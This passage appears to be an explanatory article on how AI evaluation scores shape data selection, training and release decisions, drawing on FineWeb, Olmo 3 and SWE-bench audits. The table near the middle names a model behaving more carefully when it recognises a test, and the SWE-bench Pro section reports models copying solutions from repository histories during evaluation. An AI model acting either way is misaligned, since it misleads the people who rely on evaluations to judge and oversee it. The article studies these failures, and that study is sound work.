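# How AI evaluation results affect developers' training and release decisions, and when they do not

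## What links an evaluation result to a developer's decision?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an evaluation is any structured test of a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test their models throughout development, and academic groups, independent laboratories and government bodies test them too. The results can change what a developer trains a model on, which version it ships, what protections it adds and whether it releases the model at all, but they can also have no effect on these decisions.

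Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the field's default method and traces its influence on system design, purchasing and oversight. It also points out that benchmarks rarely define what counts as adequate performance for a given purpose. If a model scores 82% on a medical exam, someone still has to judge whether that is good enough to release it, and for whom.

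El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat evaluation as part of a company's decision-making process, in which results govern whether the company approves a deployment, rolls it back or escalates a problem. This describes a company where the process works. In practice, several steps link a result to a decision, and each of them can fail.

### How developers make and release a model

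The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean training data. They then pre-train the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to give it a broad base of knowledge. Test results can already inform decisions at these stages. A team can train small trial models on different mixtures of data and compare their scores before it commits to the expensive full run. During the run, it can test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that drops 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after its developers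 refresh the data. The drop matters far more than the score itself because it suggests that the change broke something.

After the initial large-scale training, developers use post-training to shape the model's skills and behaviour. They may train the model further on examples from one field, or reward it for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they don't. They typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is probably the stage where a test score leads most directly to a change in the model. Post-training can also produce several candidate checkpoints, from which someone has to choose.

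Users rarely interact with a model on its own, because developers build it into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. When building the system, developers can add safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or conduct, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. They can also build safeguards into training and into monitoring after release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. A developer can therefore respond to a bad test result by tightening the filter instead of retraining the model.

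Developers can choose how widely to release a system. They can use it in-house, offer it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) for anyone to download. They may also publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added. After release, developers monitor the system's performance, gather feedback and ship updates, so a new evaluation result can lead to another decision. They are less able to change a release once they have published the weights, because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

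Training decisions change the model through its data, its rewards or the choice of which checkpoint to carry forward. Release decisions take the model more or less as it is and determine who gets it, when, and with which safeguards. Training decisions tend to be small, frequent and invisible from outside, while release decisions are rarer and visible to the public. A result can matter for one kind of decision and not the other. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments with digital products, gives the example of a test on one debugging task. The result can help developers repair a coding agent, but whether the weakness should delay deployment depends on how often users run into it and how serious the consequences are. Other tests serve as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure may stop a launch even though average quality has improved.

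### Six links from result to change

A result that changes a product passes through six links:

1. Somebody produces a result.
2. The result reaches a person who can decide.
3. That person believes it and finds it relevant.
4. A decision changes.
5. The system or its release changes.
6. A re-test, meaning a second run of the same evaluation on a later version, shows the effect.

Suppose a company offers a general chat assistant, and researchers at a children's hospital test it with 200 questions that ask for a drug dose but leave out the child's weight. The safe response is to ask for the weight, but the assistant names a dose in 70 cases. After the researchers publish their results, someone on the company's health team forwards the paper to the head of post-training. She has her staff rerun the questions on the current model, gets a similar number, and concludes that real parents ask such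 questions. She moves two engineers off another project to write training examples in which the assistant asks for missing facts. The company releases the next version with that training, and the researchers count 12 failures when they rerun their questions.

If instead nobody writes the 200 questions, there is no result, and the assistant seems fine to outsiders. If the paper exists but nobody reads it, the next version behaves as before. The same happens if the head of post-training reads it and decides that the researchers tested an outdated version, or if she accepts its findings but judges other faults more urgent. The three cases in which the paper exists look the same from the hospital. The neutral term for what the researchers observe is non-response, meaning no relevant change in a system or decision after a result was available. Non-response does not by itself show that anyone ignored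 the result.

When the link breaks at a later step, outsiders see different evidence. The company may announce a fix and then drop the version that contained it because the new training made the assistant ask needless questions about everything. Outsiders then see a promise and an unchanged product. Or the company may ship the fix but nobody repeats the test, so the 70 failures stay on the public record even though they are no longer reliable evidence about the current assistant. A generally better model might also have cut the failures to 12 even if nobody at the company had read the paper, so a good re-test alone cannot establish that the result caused the change.

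Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, put part of this chain into mathematics. They consider a firm whose AI agent has some reliability in week $t$, written $\theta_t$, which nobody can observe directly. It moves according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g(e_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the effort engineers put into repairs, $g(e_t)$ is the improvement that effort brings, and $\eta_t$ covers everything else that affects the system, such as a supplier's unannounced change to the underlying model. Evaluation gives the firm an estimate of $\theta_t$. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs in response to that estimate, because it has no repair capacity or fixed its schedule in advance, testing does not change expected losses from failures. The firm then loses what it spends on testing, however accurate the tests are. More generally, a finding has no value when the best repair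 would be the same whatever the finding was.

Zara is an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. The code records show only three releases in those months that changed the agent's behaviour in production, one in April and two in the second half of July. A finding from early May could therefore have waited more than two months for the next such release.

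Zara also illustrates how a re-test can mislead. When a firm compares average scores from two batches, the difference it sees is

$$\Delta \bar{y} = \Delta\theta + \sum_r \gamma_r\,\Delta s_r + \Delta\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ marks a change from the earlier batch to the later one, $\bar{y}$ is the average score, and $\Delta\theta$ is the real change in the agent. The sum captures changes in who did the scoring, where $s_r$ is reviewer $r$'s share of a batch and $\gamma_r$ is that reviewer's fixed tendency to score high or low. The last term, $\Delta\varepsilon$, is chance. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined in May, the raw trend flattened. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations, so the change of reviewers had hidden a real improvement. Support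 tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is further evidence of improvement. Zhang and Esposito do not credit the evaluation programme with the gain, because the firm had no comparable unevaluated agent.

Whether developers believe a result and consider it relevant depends on more than the quality of the test. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of studies from 1971 to 1985, sorted the influences on use into characteristics of the evaluation and characteristics of the decision or policy setting. Those studies long predate current AI, but the division still applies reasonably well: better dosing questions don't change a launch date that management has already promised to customers. Developers can partly address this by agreeing beforehand how results will affect decisions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026)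 proposes that evaluators reporting AI tests state which decisions a result informs and which outcomes would trigger which action, such as a halted launch or closer monitoring. If the invented company had written down that more than 20 failures in 200 would delay a release, the head of post-training would have found it harder to dismiss the test as irrelevant afterwards.

### Who runs the test and who sees the result

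How a result reaches the people making decisions also depends on who ran the test. Staff who run an internal test can take the result straight to the people training the model before release, but outsiders learn of it only if the developer publishes it. Outside testers invited by the developer may also get access before release, usually on terms the developer helps set. Independent testers generally work with whatever the public can use, so their results tend to come after release, and no one at the company has to read them. A published result is any finding available outside the developer, whoever produced it, so an internal test reported in a system card counts.

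Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, map six kinds of actor around these results. The table condenses their account.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | User data, internal attack tests and commercial figures; also public benchmarks, rivals' performance, press coverage and policy requirements | Adjust training, release models |
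| Evaluators | Scores of the systems they test | Design and retire benchmarks, publish scores |
| Customers | Leaderboards, news coverage and their own experience | Adopt a system or switch to another |
| Regulators | Public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage | Require tests or disclosure, issue voluntary guidance |
| Funders | Benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents | Direct capital |
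| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents and regulatory actions | Amplify or mute what others notice |

Evaluation results affect developers partly through money from customers and investors. A high score attracts both, which gives the developer a reason to care about the next score, sometimes so much that its efforts to raise the score make it a worse measure. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. Regulators are poorly placed to check any of this because they don't directly observe a model's true capabilities or its customers' satisfaction. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators design tests mostly for model developers and product teams. A hospital choosing an assistant may therefore find that none of the published scores help it decide.

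Dave and colleagues built this map as a framework for a computer simulation, and they offer the simulation's results as hypotheses about real markets. The simulation represents in some detail how evaluation results affect developers indirectly, through customers, funders and regulators. It leaves out the internal capability tests that developers use to make deployment decisions, which may be the most direct link between evaluations and those decisions.

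### Deciding, rethinking and justifying

Even when a result reaches the right person, they can use it in different ways. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss (1979) drew on years of work with the US government to distinguish seven ways policymakers use research. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* defines the three that matter most here. In instrumental use, a finding supports a specific decision. In conceptual use, it changes how people understand a problem. In political use, people cite it to support a position they have already taken.

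The dosing result could serve in any of these ways. If the company retrains its assistant because of the paper, that is instrumental use, and it fits the six links. If the company doesn't fix the assistant, but its staff come to see missing information as a general weakness and a year later write tests for it in law and finance, that is conceptual use. Hardly anyone outside the company could trace that influence to the hospital. Carrie Conaway, writing about an earlier article by Weiss from 1977, suspects that conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use, the kind people usually have in mind. Weiss was describing government officials, who used research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. AI developers run many of their own tests and can act on some within days, so the balance between the two uses may well differ for them.

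To outsiders, political use looks the most like a case where a result influenced a decision, because there is a result and a decision that matches it. The company might set its release date in spring, receive a reassuring dosing score in summer, and cite that score in the system card as grounds for the release. A reader who has only the card cannot tell whether management based the decision on the score or had already made it when the score arrived.

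## How do evaluation scores change what a model is trained on?

Developers start using test scores long before release, when they decide what text a model will learn from. A team trains small models on different versions of the data, scores them on the same benchmarks, and keeps the version that does best. Each comparison is an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of training and compares the scores. The team then trains the full-size model on the chosen version, comparing checkpoints along the way. It adds data or practice tasks in areas where scores lag, then scores the model again. Repeating this cycle and keeping whatever raises a chosen score is called hill-climbing.

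Outsiders rarely see these decisions, so the best evidence comes from open projects, mainly at the company Hugging Face and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publish their data, their models and the experiments behind them.

### Filtering the web by benchmark score

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face turned 96 of these snapshots into a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters that were identical except for their data. To test filters, it trained each model on about 28 billion tokens. The team trained two models on every version of the data, with different random samples of the text and different random starting values,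 and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. It picked benchmarks on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and varied little between random samples. In total, it trained more than 70 models, which took roughly 80,000 hours of chip time.

These scores led the team to abandon its assumption that removing near-duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots would produce a better model. It had worked back from the newest snapshot to the oldest, which removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on that text did little better than models trained with the duplicates left in, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb, a competing dataset. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text it had kept and another on the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better,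 and the team found that the kept text contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. It then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and brought the scores level with RefinedWeb's.

This mistake was useful because it gave the team a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. The team computed more than 50 statistics for both, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and looked for values that were more common in the worse text. This gave 16 candidate filters. After training models to test them, the team kept the three that raised the average benchmark score most. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the score by about 1%. The team also considered how much text a filter removed. Among the filters it borrowed from an older dataset, it left out the one with the largest effect, which drops every line that lacks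 closing punctuation, because it removed around 30% of the text.

The same project produced FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of educational pages. A language model graded 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team used those grades to train a classifier to score the whole dataset. The team kept pages with a score of 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. In a comparison at 350 billion training tokens, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filtering also reduced the share of pages about business, law, entertainment and travel. The team chose the cut-off as a compromise between performance on exam-like benchmarks and on others such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. A team that judged its data by questions about law or travel might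 well have kept different pages. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks and mostly small experiments, and that tests closer to actual use might be more reliable.

### How often small experiments pick the right data

A team that chooses data this way normally never learns whether it chose correctly, because it can't afford to train the full-size model on the rejected data as well. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran that missing comparison at a modest scale. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the starting values and the order of the data). That makes 1,050 models. They then asked how often a small model picks the dataset that proves better at 1 billion parameters:

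$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (A,B) \text{ with } (p_A-p_B)(q_A-q_B)>0}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two datasets, $p$ is the performance predicted for a dataset from the small experiment, and $q$ is the average score of the three large models trained on that dataset. The product is positive when the same dataset has the higher $p$ and the higher $q$, and negative when one dataset has the higher $p$ and the other has the higher $q$.

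Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The ranking was correct for about 80% of pairs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong, compared with 150 for a coin toss. Many of the errors probably involve datasets of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice matters little. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same amount of compute than ranking the datasets at one small size.

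How well small experiments predict the ranking of training datasets depends on the benchmark. Tiny experiments predicted the ranking on the easier ARC questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the experiment was a partly finished 1-billion-parameter run. One difficulty is that a small model may fail every programming problem whatever its training data, so its accuracy cannot separate good data from bad. The probability it gives to the correct answer can still differ. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability instead, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from a trivial level to about 80%. Two mathematics benchmarks showed no such improvement.

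All of these figures are for extrapolation from very small models to a 1-billion-parameter model. Commercial developers extrapolate much further, so the 80% figure may not hold for them.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which benchmarks to trust. They measured two properties:

$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{i,j}|m_i-m_j|}{\bar{m}}\qquad\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{s}{\bar{c}}$$

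Signal is the largest score gap between any two models in a group trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. A benchmark can be noisy even late in training. Across the final 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the harder ARC questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79 and accounted for about 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

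Developers can raise this ratio. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects within MMLU and kept only the 16 with the best ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points even though the test was shorter. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the worst ratios, so some subjects may be noisy because their questions are badly written. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also raised decision accuracy, from 68.9% to 71.3% for an average of 30 tasks.

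The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is according to the model, divided by the answer's length. With this measure, results from models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training datasets would rank higher at 1 billion parameters in 90% of pairs on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 51%. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte at both sizes, so small models predicted which data would make correct answers more probable in a large model. This does not establish whether the same data also leads to the most correct answers, and in mathematics Magnusson and colleagues could not predict accuracy this way.

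### From scores to a recipe

Both of these studies came from the Allen Institute for AI, which applied their ideas when it built its next models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The test suite for the early stages has 43 tasks. The team tested small models on a version that measures bits per byte and kept a harder version for the final run and the stages after it. The team removed BoolQ because models tended to swing between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other.

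To choose the mixture of text, the team first sorted it into domains, such as 24 web topics. It then trained a swarm of models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different random mixture, using about five models per domain. From their scores it fitted a formula for each task that predicts performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. In symbols, the search was for

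$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{b}_j(w)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_i T\le r\,n_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of domain $i$, and $\hat{b}_j(w)$ is the predicted bits per byte on task $j$, where lower is better. The constraint stops the search from repeating scarce text too often. In it, $T$ is the total budget of about 6 trillion tokens, $n_i$ is the number of tokens available in domain $i$, and $r$ is the permitted number of repeats, roughly four to seven.

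The list of tasks is part of this formula, so changing the list can change what the model is trained on. When Ettinger and colleagues swapped in suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or programming, the procedure produced data mixtures that favoured the skill being emphasised. This is unusually direct evidence that evaluation shapes training data, because the team varied the tests and observed the result. With the regular suite, the chosen mixture contained far more science and software text than the web does, and its programming data favoured Python over Java. Optimising for an average can still make individual tasks worse. In a check with 1-billion-parameter models, average performance improved, but performance fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks.

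The team developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger model. Training and evaluating that model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at about $2.75 million, so the team could hardly train the model again with the second-best mixture.

The team could still make choices during training. To follow the 32-billion-parameter model's progress, it regularly averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and tested the result, because scores from a single checkpoint partway through training are unreliable. It ran the second stage of training twice in parallel, merged the two models and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. At the start of post-training, it tried four learning rates (how strongly each batch of examples changes the model) side by side for 36 hours, then spent about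 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. After the model's release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

### Repairing weak areas

The team used the second stage of training to target particular weaknesses. The stage had room for 100 billion tokens, and the team wanted large gains in mathematics and programming and smaller ones elsewhere. To test a candidate source with little compute, it mixed 5 billion tokens from the source with 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training a model on the mixture, and compared the result with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources, did 80 such runs and kept five sources.

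One of those sources, TinyMATH, was built from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with separate training and test questions. For each of the 7,500 training questions, the team generated 100 similar problems, then added solutions in Python and conversational explanations. Ettinger and colleagues state openly that they did this to raise performance on MATH. In a trial, the model's score rose by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These gains are measured against the model before the trial, not against one given the same extra training on web text alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself. The team did make the comparison with web text for a set of quiz questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. Those questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points more than web text did.

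A dataset's licence can matter more to a developer than its effect on a score. A public dataset of rewritten Python code raised accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 10.3 points, but the team wanted data with a permissive licence and built its own version. With 5 billion tokens, that version raised accuracy by 5.0 points.

The team then tested promising sources together in five major rounds, using complete 100-billion-token mixtures and adding new sources as they proved useful. It also briefly post-trained the resulting models to see whether the gains lasted.

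A team that has made hundreds of decisions using the same tests needs another way to check whether the model has improved more broadly. It can use a held-out test, which developers keep out of training and development so that the score is not a product of optimisation. The Allen Institute took this precaution in its open recipe for post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes separate development and test sets, and a search for test questions in public training datasets. The team could look at one set every day and use the other to check whether its choices had worked on tasks it hadn't been watching. Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on post-training, lists the skills that the Tülu 3 tests covered, including knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

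The Olmo 3 team held out four benchmarks and did not run them on the model before release. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model (the model before post-training) with its predecessor of the same size.

| Area | Development tests, OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 | Held-out test, OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 to 61.9 | DeepMind Math: 22.0 to 29.6 |
| Programming | 20.5 to 39.7 | LBPP: 8.2 to 21.8 |
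| Science questions | 75.3 to 74.5 | MMLU Pro: 46.9 to 49.7 |

The gains in mathematics and programming also appear on tests the team had not optimised for, so the model probably did not just learn the quirks of the development tests. The score on BBH, the fourth held-out benchmark and a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 77.6. But the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 62.2 to 53.8, even though MedQA was in the development suite and medical knowledge was one of the subjects the team had prioritised when choosing tests. The two models differ in many ways, so the heavier emphasis on mathematics and code may not have caused the drop. Whatever the cause, the team released the model with this weakness even though its development tests could detect it.

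### How a benchmark becomes a training environment

Developers can also use the test itself for training, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A programming benchmark typically contains a problem, an isolated computer environment called a sandbox, and a set of checks that a correct program passes. To evaluate a model, the developer runs the checks on its programs and records the share of problems it solves. To train the model, the developer lets it attempt each problem several times and uses the same checks to assign rewards, for example 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely.

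*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the final stage of post-training for OLMo 2. With Olmo 3, the team extended the method to programming and general chat. It works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't easily check whether a letter of condolence is good, so training on such tasks needs another source of reward, such as a second model acting as judge. A benchmark with automatic scoring is therefore probably easier to adapt for training than one that needs human graders, even if the second measures something people care about more.

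The invented hospital test of drug-dose questions could influence training in the same way. Suppose the company's engineers write 5,000 new requests that each leave out a needed fact, such as a child's weight or an allergy, and a checker that gives a reward when the assistant asks for it. The test would then have shaped the model even if none of the hospital's 200 questions appeared in the training data. The engineers would also have to include requests with nothing missing, and withhold the reward when the assistant asks anyway, so that it doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

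According to Lambert, an online hub already offers more than 2,500 training environments that also serve as evaluations, including versions of the AIME mathematics contest and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. He sees the field moving towards code that a team writes once and uses for both training and evaluation. This saves effort, but if the code that checks answers accepts a wrong one, the model learns to give it and the evaluation counts it as correct.

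### When a score difference should change a decision

All of these choices rest on differences between scores, and some of the differences are chance. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model gets a different score each time it takes the test. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and a team runs the test $k$ times on each of two models, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

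$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

During work on Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues measured $\sigma$ by running each benchmark three times on 14 models. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 1.48 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is then about 2.1 points with one run per model and about 1.05 with four. Two equally good models will differ by more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty. A team that accepts that error rate therefore needs a gap of roughly 4 points with one run per model, or 2 points with four. The table applies the formula to five of Lambert's measurements.

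| Benchmark | $\sigma$ | SE, one run each | SE, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1.48 | 2.09 | 1.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.88 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A one-point gain is convincing on MMLU and close to meaningless on GPQA. More runs always help, but Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern suite for AI agents can cost more than $100,000. He suspects that such tests are noisier than the ones in the table.

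The formula leaves out variation between training runs. If a team trains two models on the same data with different seeds, they will differ somewhat even after endless retesting. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between such runs could reach 2 percentage points for some datasets at 1 billion parameters. If $\tau$ stands for this variation and the team trains one model per dataset, the standard error becomes

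$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)}$$

With $\tau=2$ and GPQA's noise, four test runs per model leave a standard error of about 3.0 points, and more testing cannot bring it below 2.8. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different models and benchmarks. A team choosing which of two finished checkpoints to release can ignore $\tau$, because it will release the exact checkpoint it tested. But a team choosing a dataset for its next model needs to account for $\tau$, ideally by training more than one model on each dataset, as the FineWeb team did.

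Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can also mislead a team. Suppose it tests ten equally good checkpoints once each on GPQA and picks the winner. With normally distributed noise, the winning score will on average be about 2.3 points too high. The choice does no harm, since the checkpoints are equally good, but the team should test the winner again before it reports a score or concludes that the last change improved the model.

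A score difference can also be too uncertain to publish but still good enough to act on. If two data mixtures are otherwise equal, a team loses nothing by choosing the one with the slightly higher score. It needs stronger evidence when the change has a large downside, such as a filter that discards a fifth of the text. El Filali and Bedar distinguish developers who check their own model for regressions from users who consult rankings. This reasoning suits developers much better because they can keep the prompts, software and hardware fixed. Two companies may differ in all three, which is why Lambert treats a gap of about one point between the scores in their press releases as noise.

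### What closed developers keep to themselves

Commercial developers reveal very little about this process. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their choices of training text as trade secrets. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3 and Mixtral, but their developers did not publish the training data. *Tulu 3* describes a similar lack of information about post-training data, code and recipes.

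In a rare general description, Lambert says that laboratories repeatedly adjust training to raise scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations, then publicly report a subset of them. He thinks a good internal evaluation is valuable mainly for its statistical power, because less noise makes training runs easier to compare. This is one person's account, and he cites no source for the number. He has worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both open projects, so he may know the closed laboratories mostly from the outside. The number is still plausible, given that the Olmo 3 team used 43 tasks for its base model alone.

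Lambert adds that laboratories don't disclose which public benchmarks they held out and which they repeatedly tuned their models to improve on. Without that information, a reader of a system card cannot tell whether a five-point gain reflects a broadly better model or a few billion tokens of practice material written for that test. The reader also cannot see how many data mixtures the company tried, which scores got worse, or whether the company's internal list ever included a weakness that outsiders reported.

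Lambert points out that the training questions of the MATH and GSM8K benchmarks were high-quality data, and that training on them is a rational choice for a laboratory that doesn't track those benchmarks. The Allen Institute published how it used MATH, so readers can discount Olmo 3's score on that benchmark and look at the held-out test instead. When a developer is closed, readers usually don't know which scores to discount.

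## What happens to a score once developers optimise for it?

A score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score can stop reflecting ability in several ways, so developers can't work out from the law alone what went wrong or how to fix it.

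In the invented hospital test, the assistant's failures fell from 70 to 12 out of 200 questions after the company retrained it. That drop could reflect a real improvement or one of the causes in this table.

| Mechanism | How it could lower the failure count | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The hospital's questions and the right responses were in the training data | New questions of the same kind |
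| Choosing the best of many variants | The company ran the test on many versions and released the luckiest one | A second test of the released version |
| Learning the test's format | The assistant learned to ask for a weight when a request is worded like the hospital's | Requests in parents' own words |
| Test recognition | The assistant is more careful when it recognises a test | Its behaviour in ordinary use |

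In all four cases the result has influenced what the company trains or releases, but parents benefit less than one would expect from the numbers, or not at all.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It can happen without intent to cheat, because developers train on much of the public web, which includes benchmark questions and solutions. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

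SWE-bench Verified is a more recent and better documented case. Each task in this programming benchmark comes from a reported problem, since fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. Developers came to report their scores on it as standard when releasing a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to stop too.

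OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

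That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the solutions would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were already at 81%. Contamination helps a model exceed this limit, because a model that has memorised the original fix has the name of the function too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it.

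To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The company published examples but did not say how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can correct the old scores for memorisation.

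OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. By then, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers in a separate review found 249, or 34% of the set.

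Some of these flaws raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lax and could pass an incomplete fix. About a quarter of the tasks have other flaws, which mostly make a correct solution likely to fail. A score of 80.3% is therefore suspiciously high, although a model can sometimes guess what a flawed test requires. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which fits OpenAI's figures fairly well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This copying inflates the score in the same way as contamination,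 although strictly speaking it is different because the models found the answers during the test.

These errors can affect safety decisions as well as marketing. OpenAI also uses coding evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, and tests that reject correct solutions can make it look less capable.

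### Choosing the best of many variants

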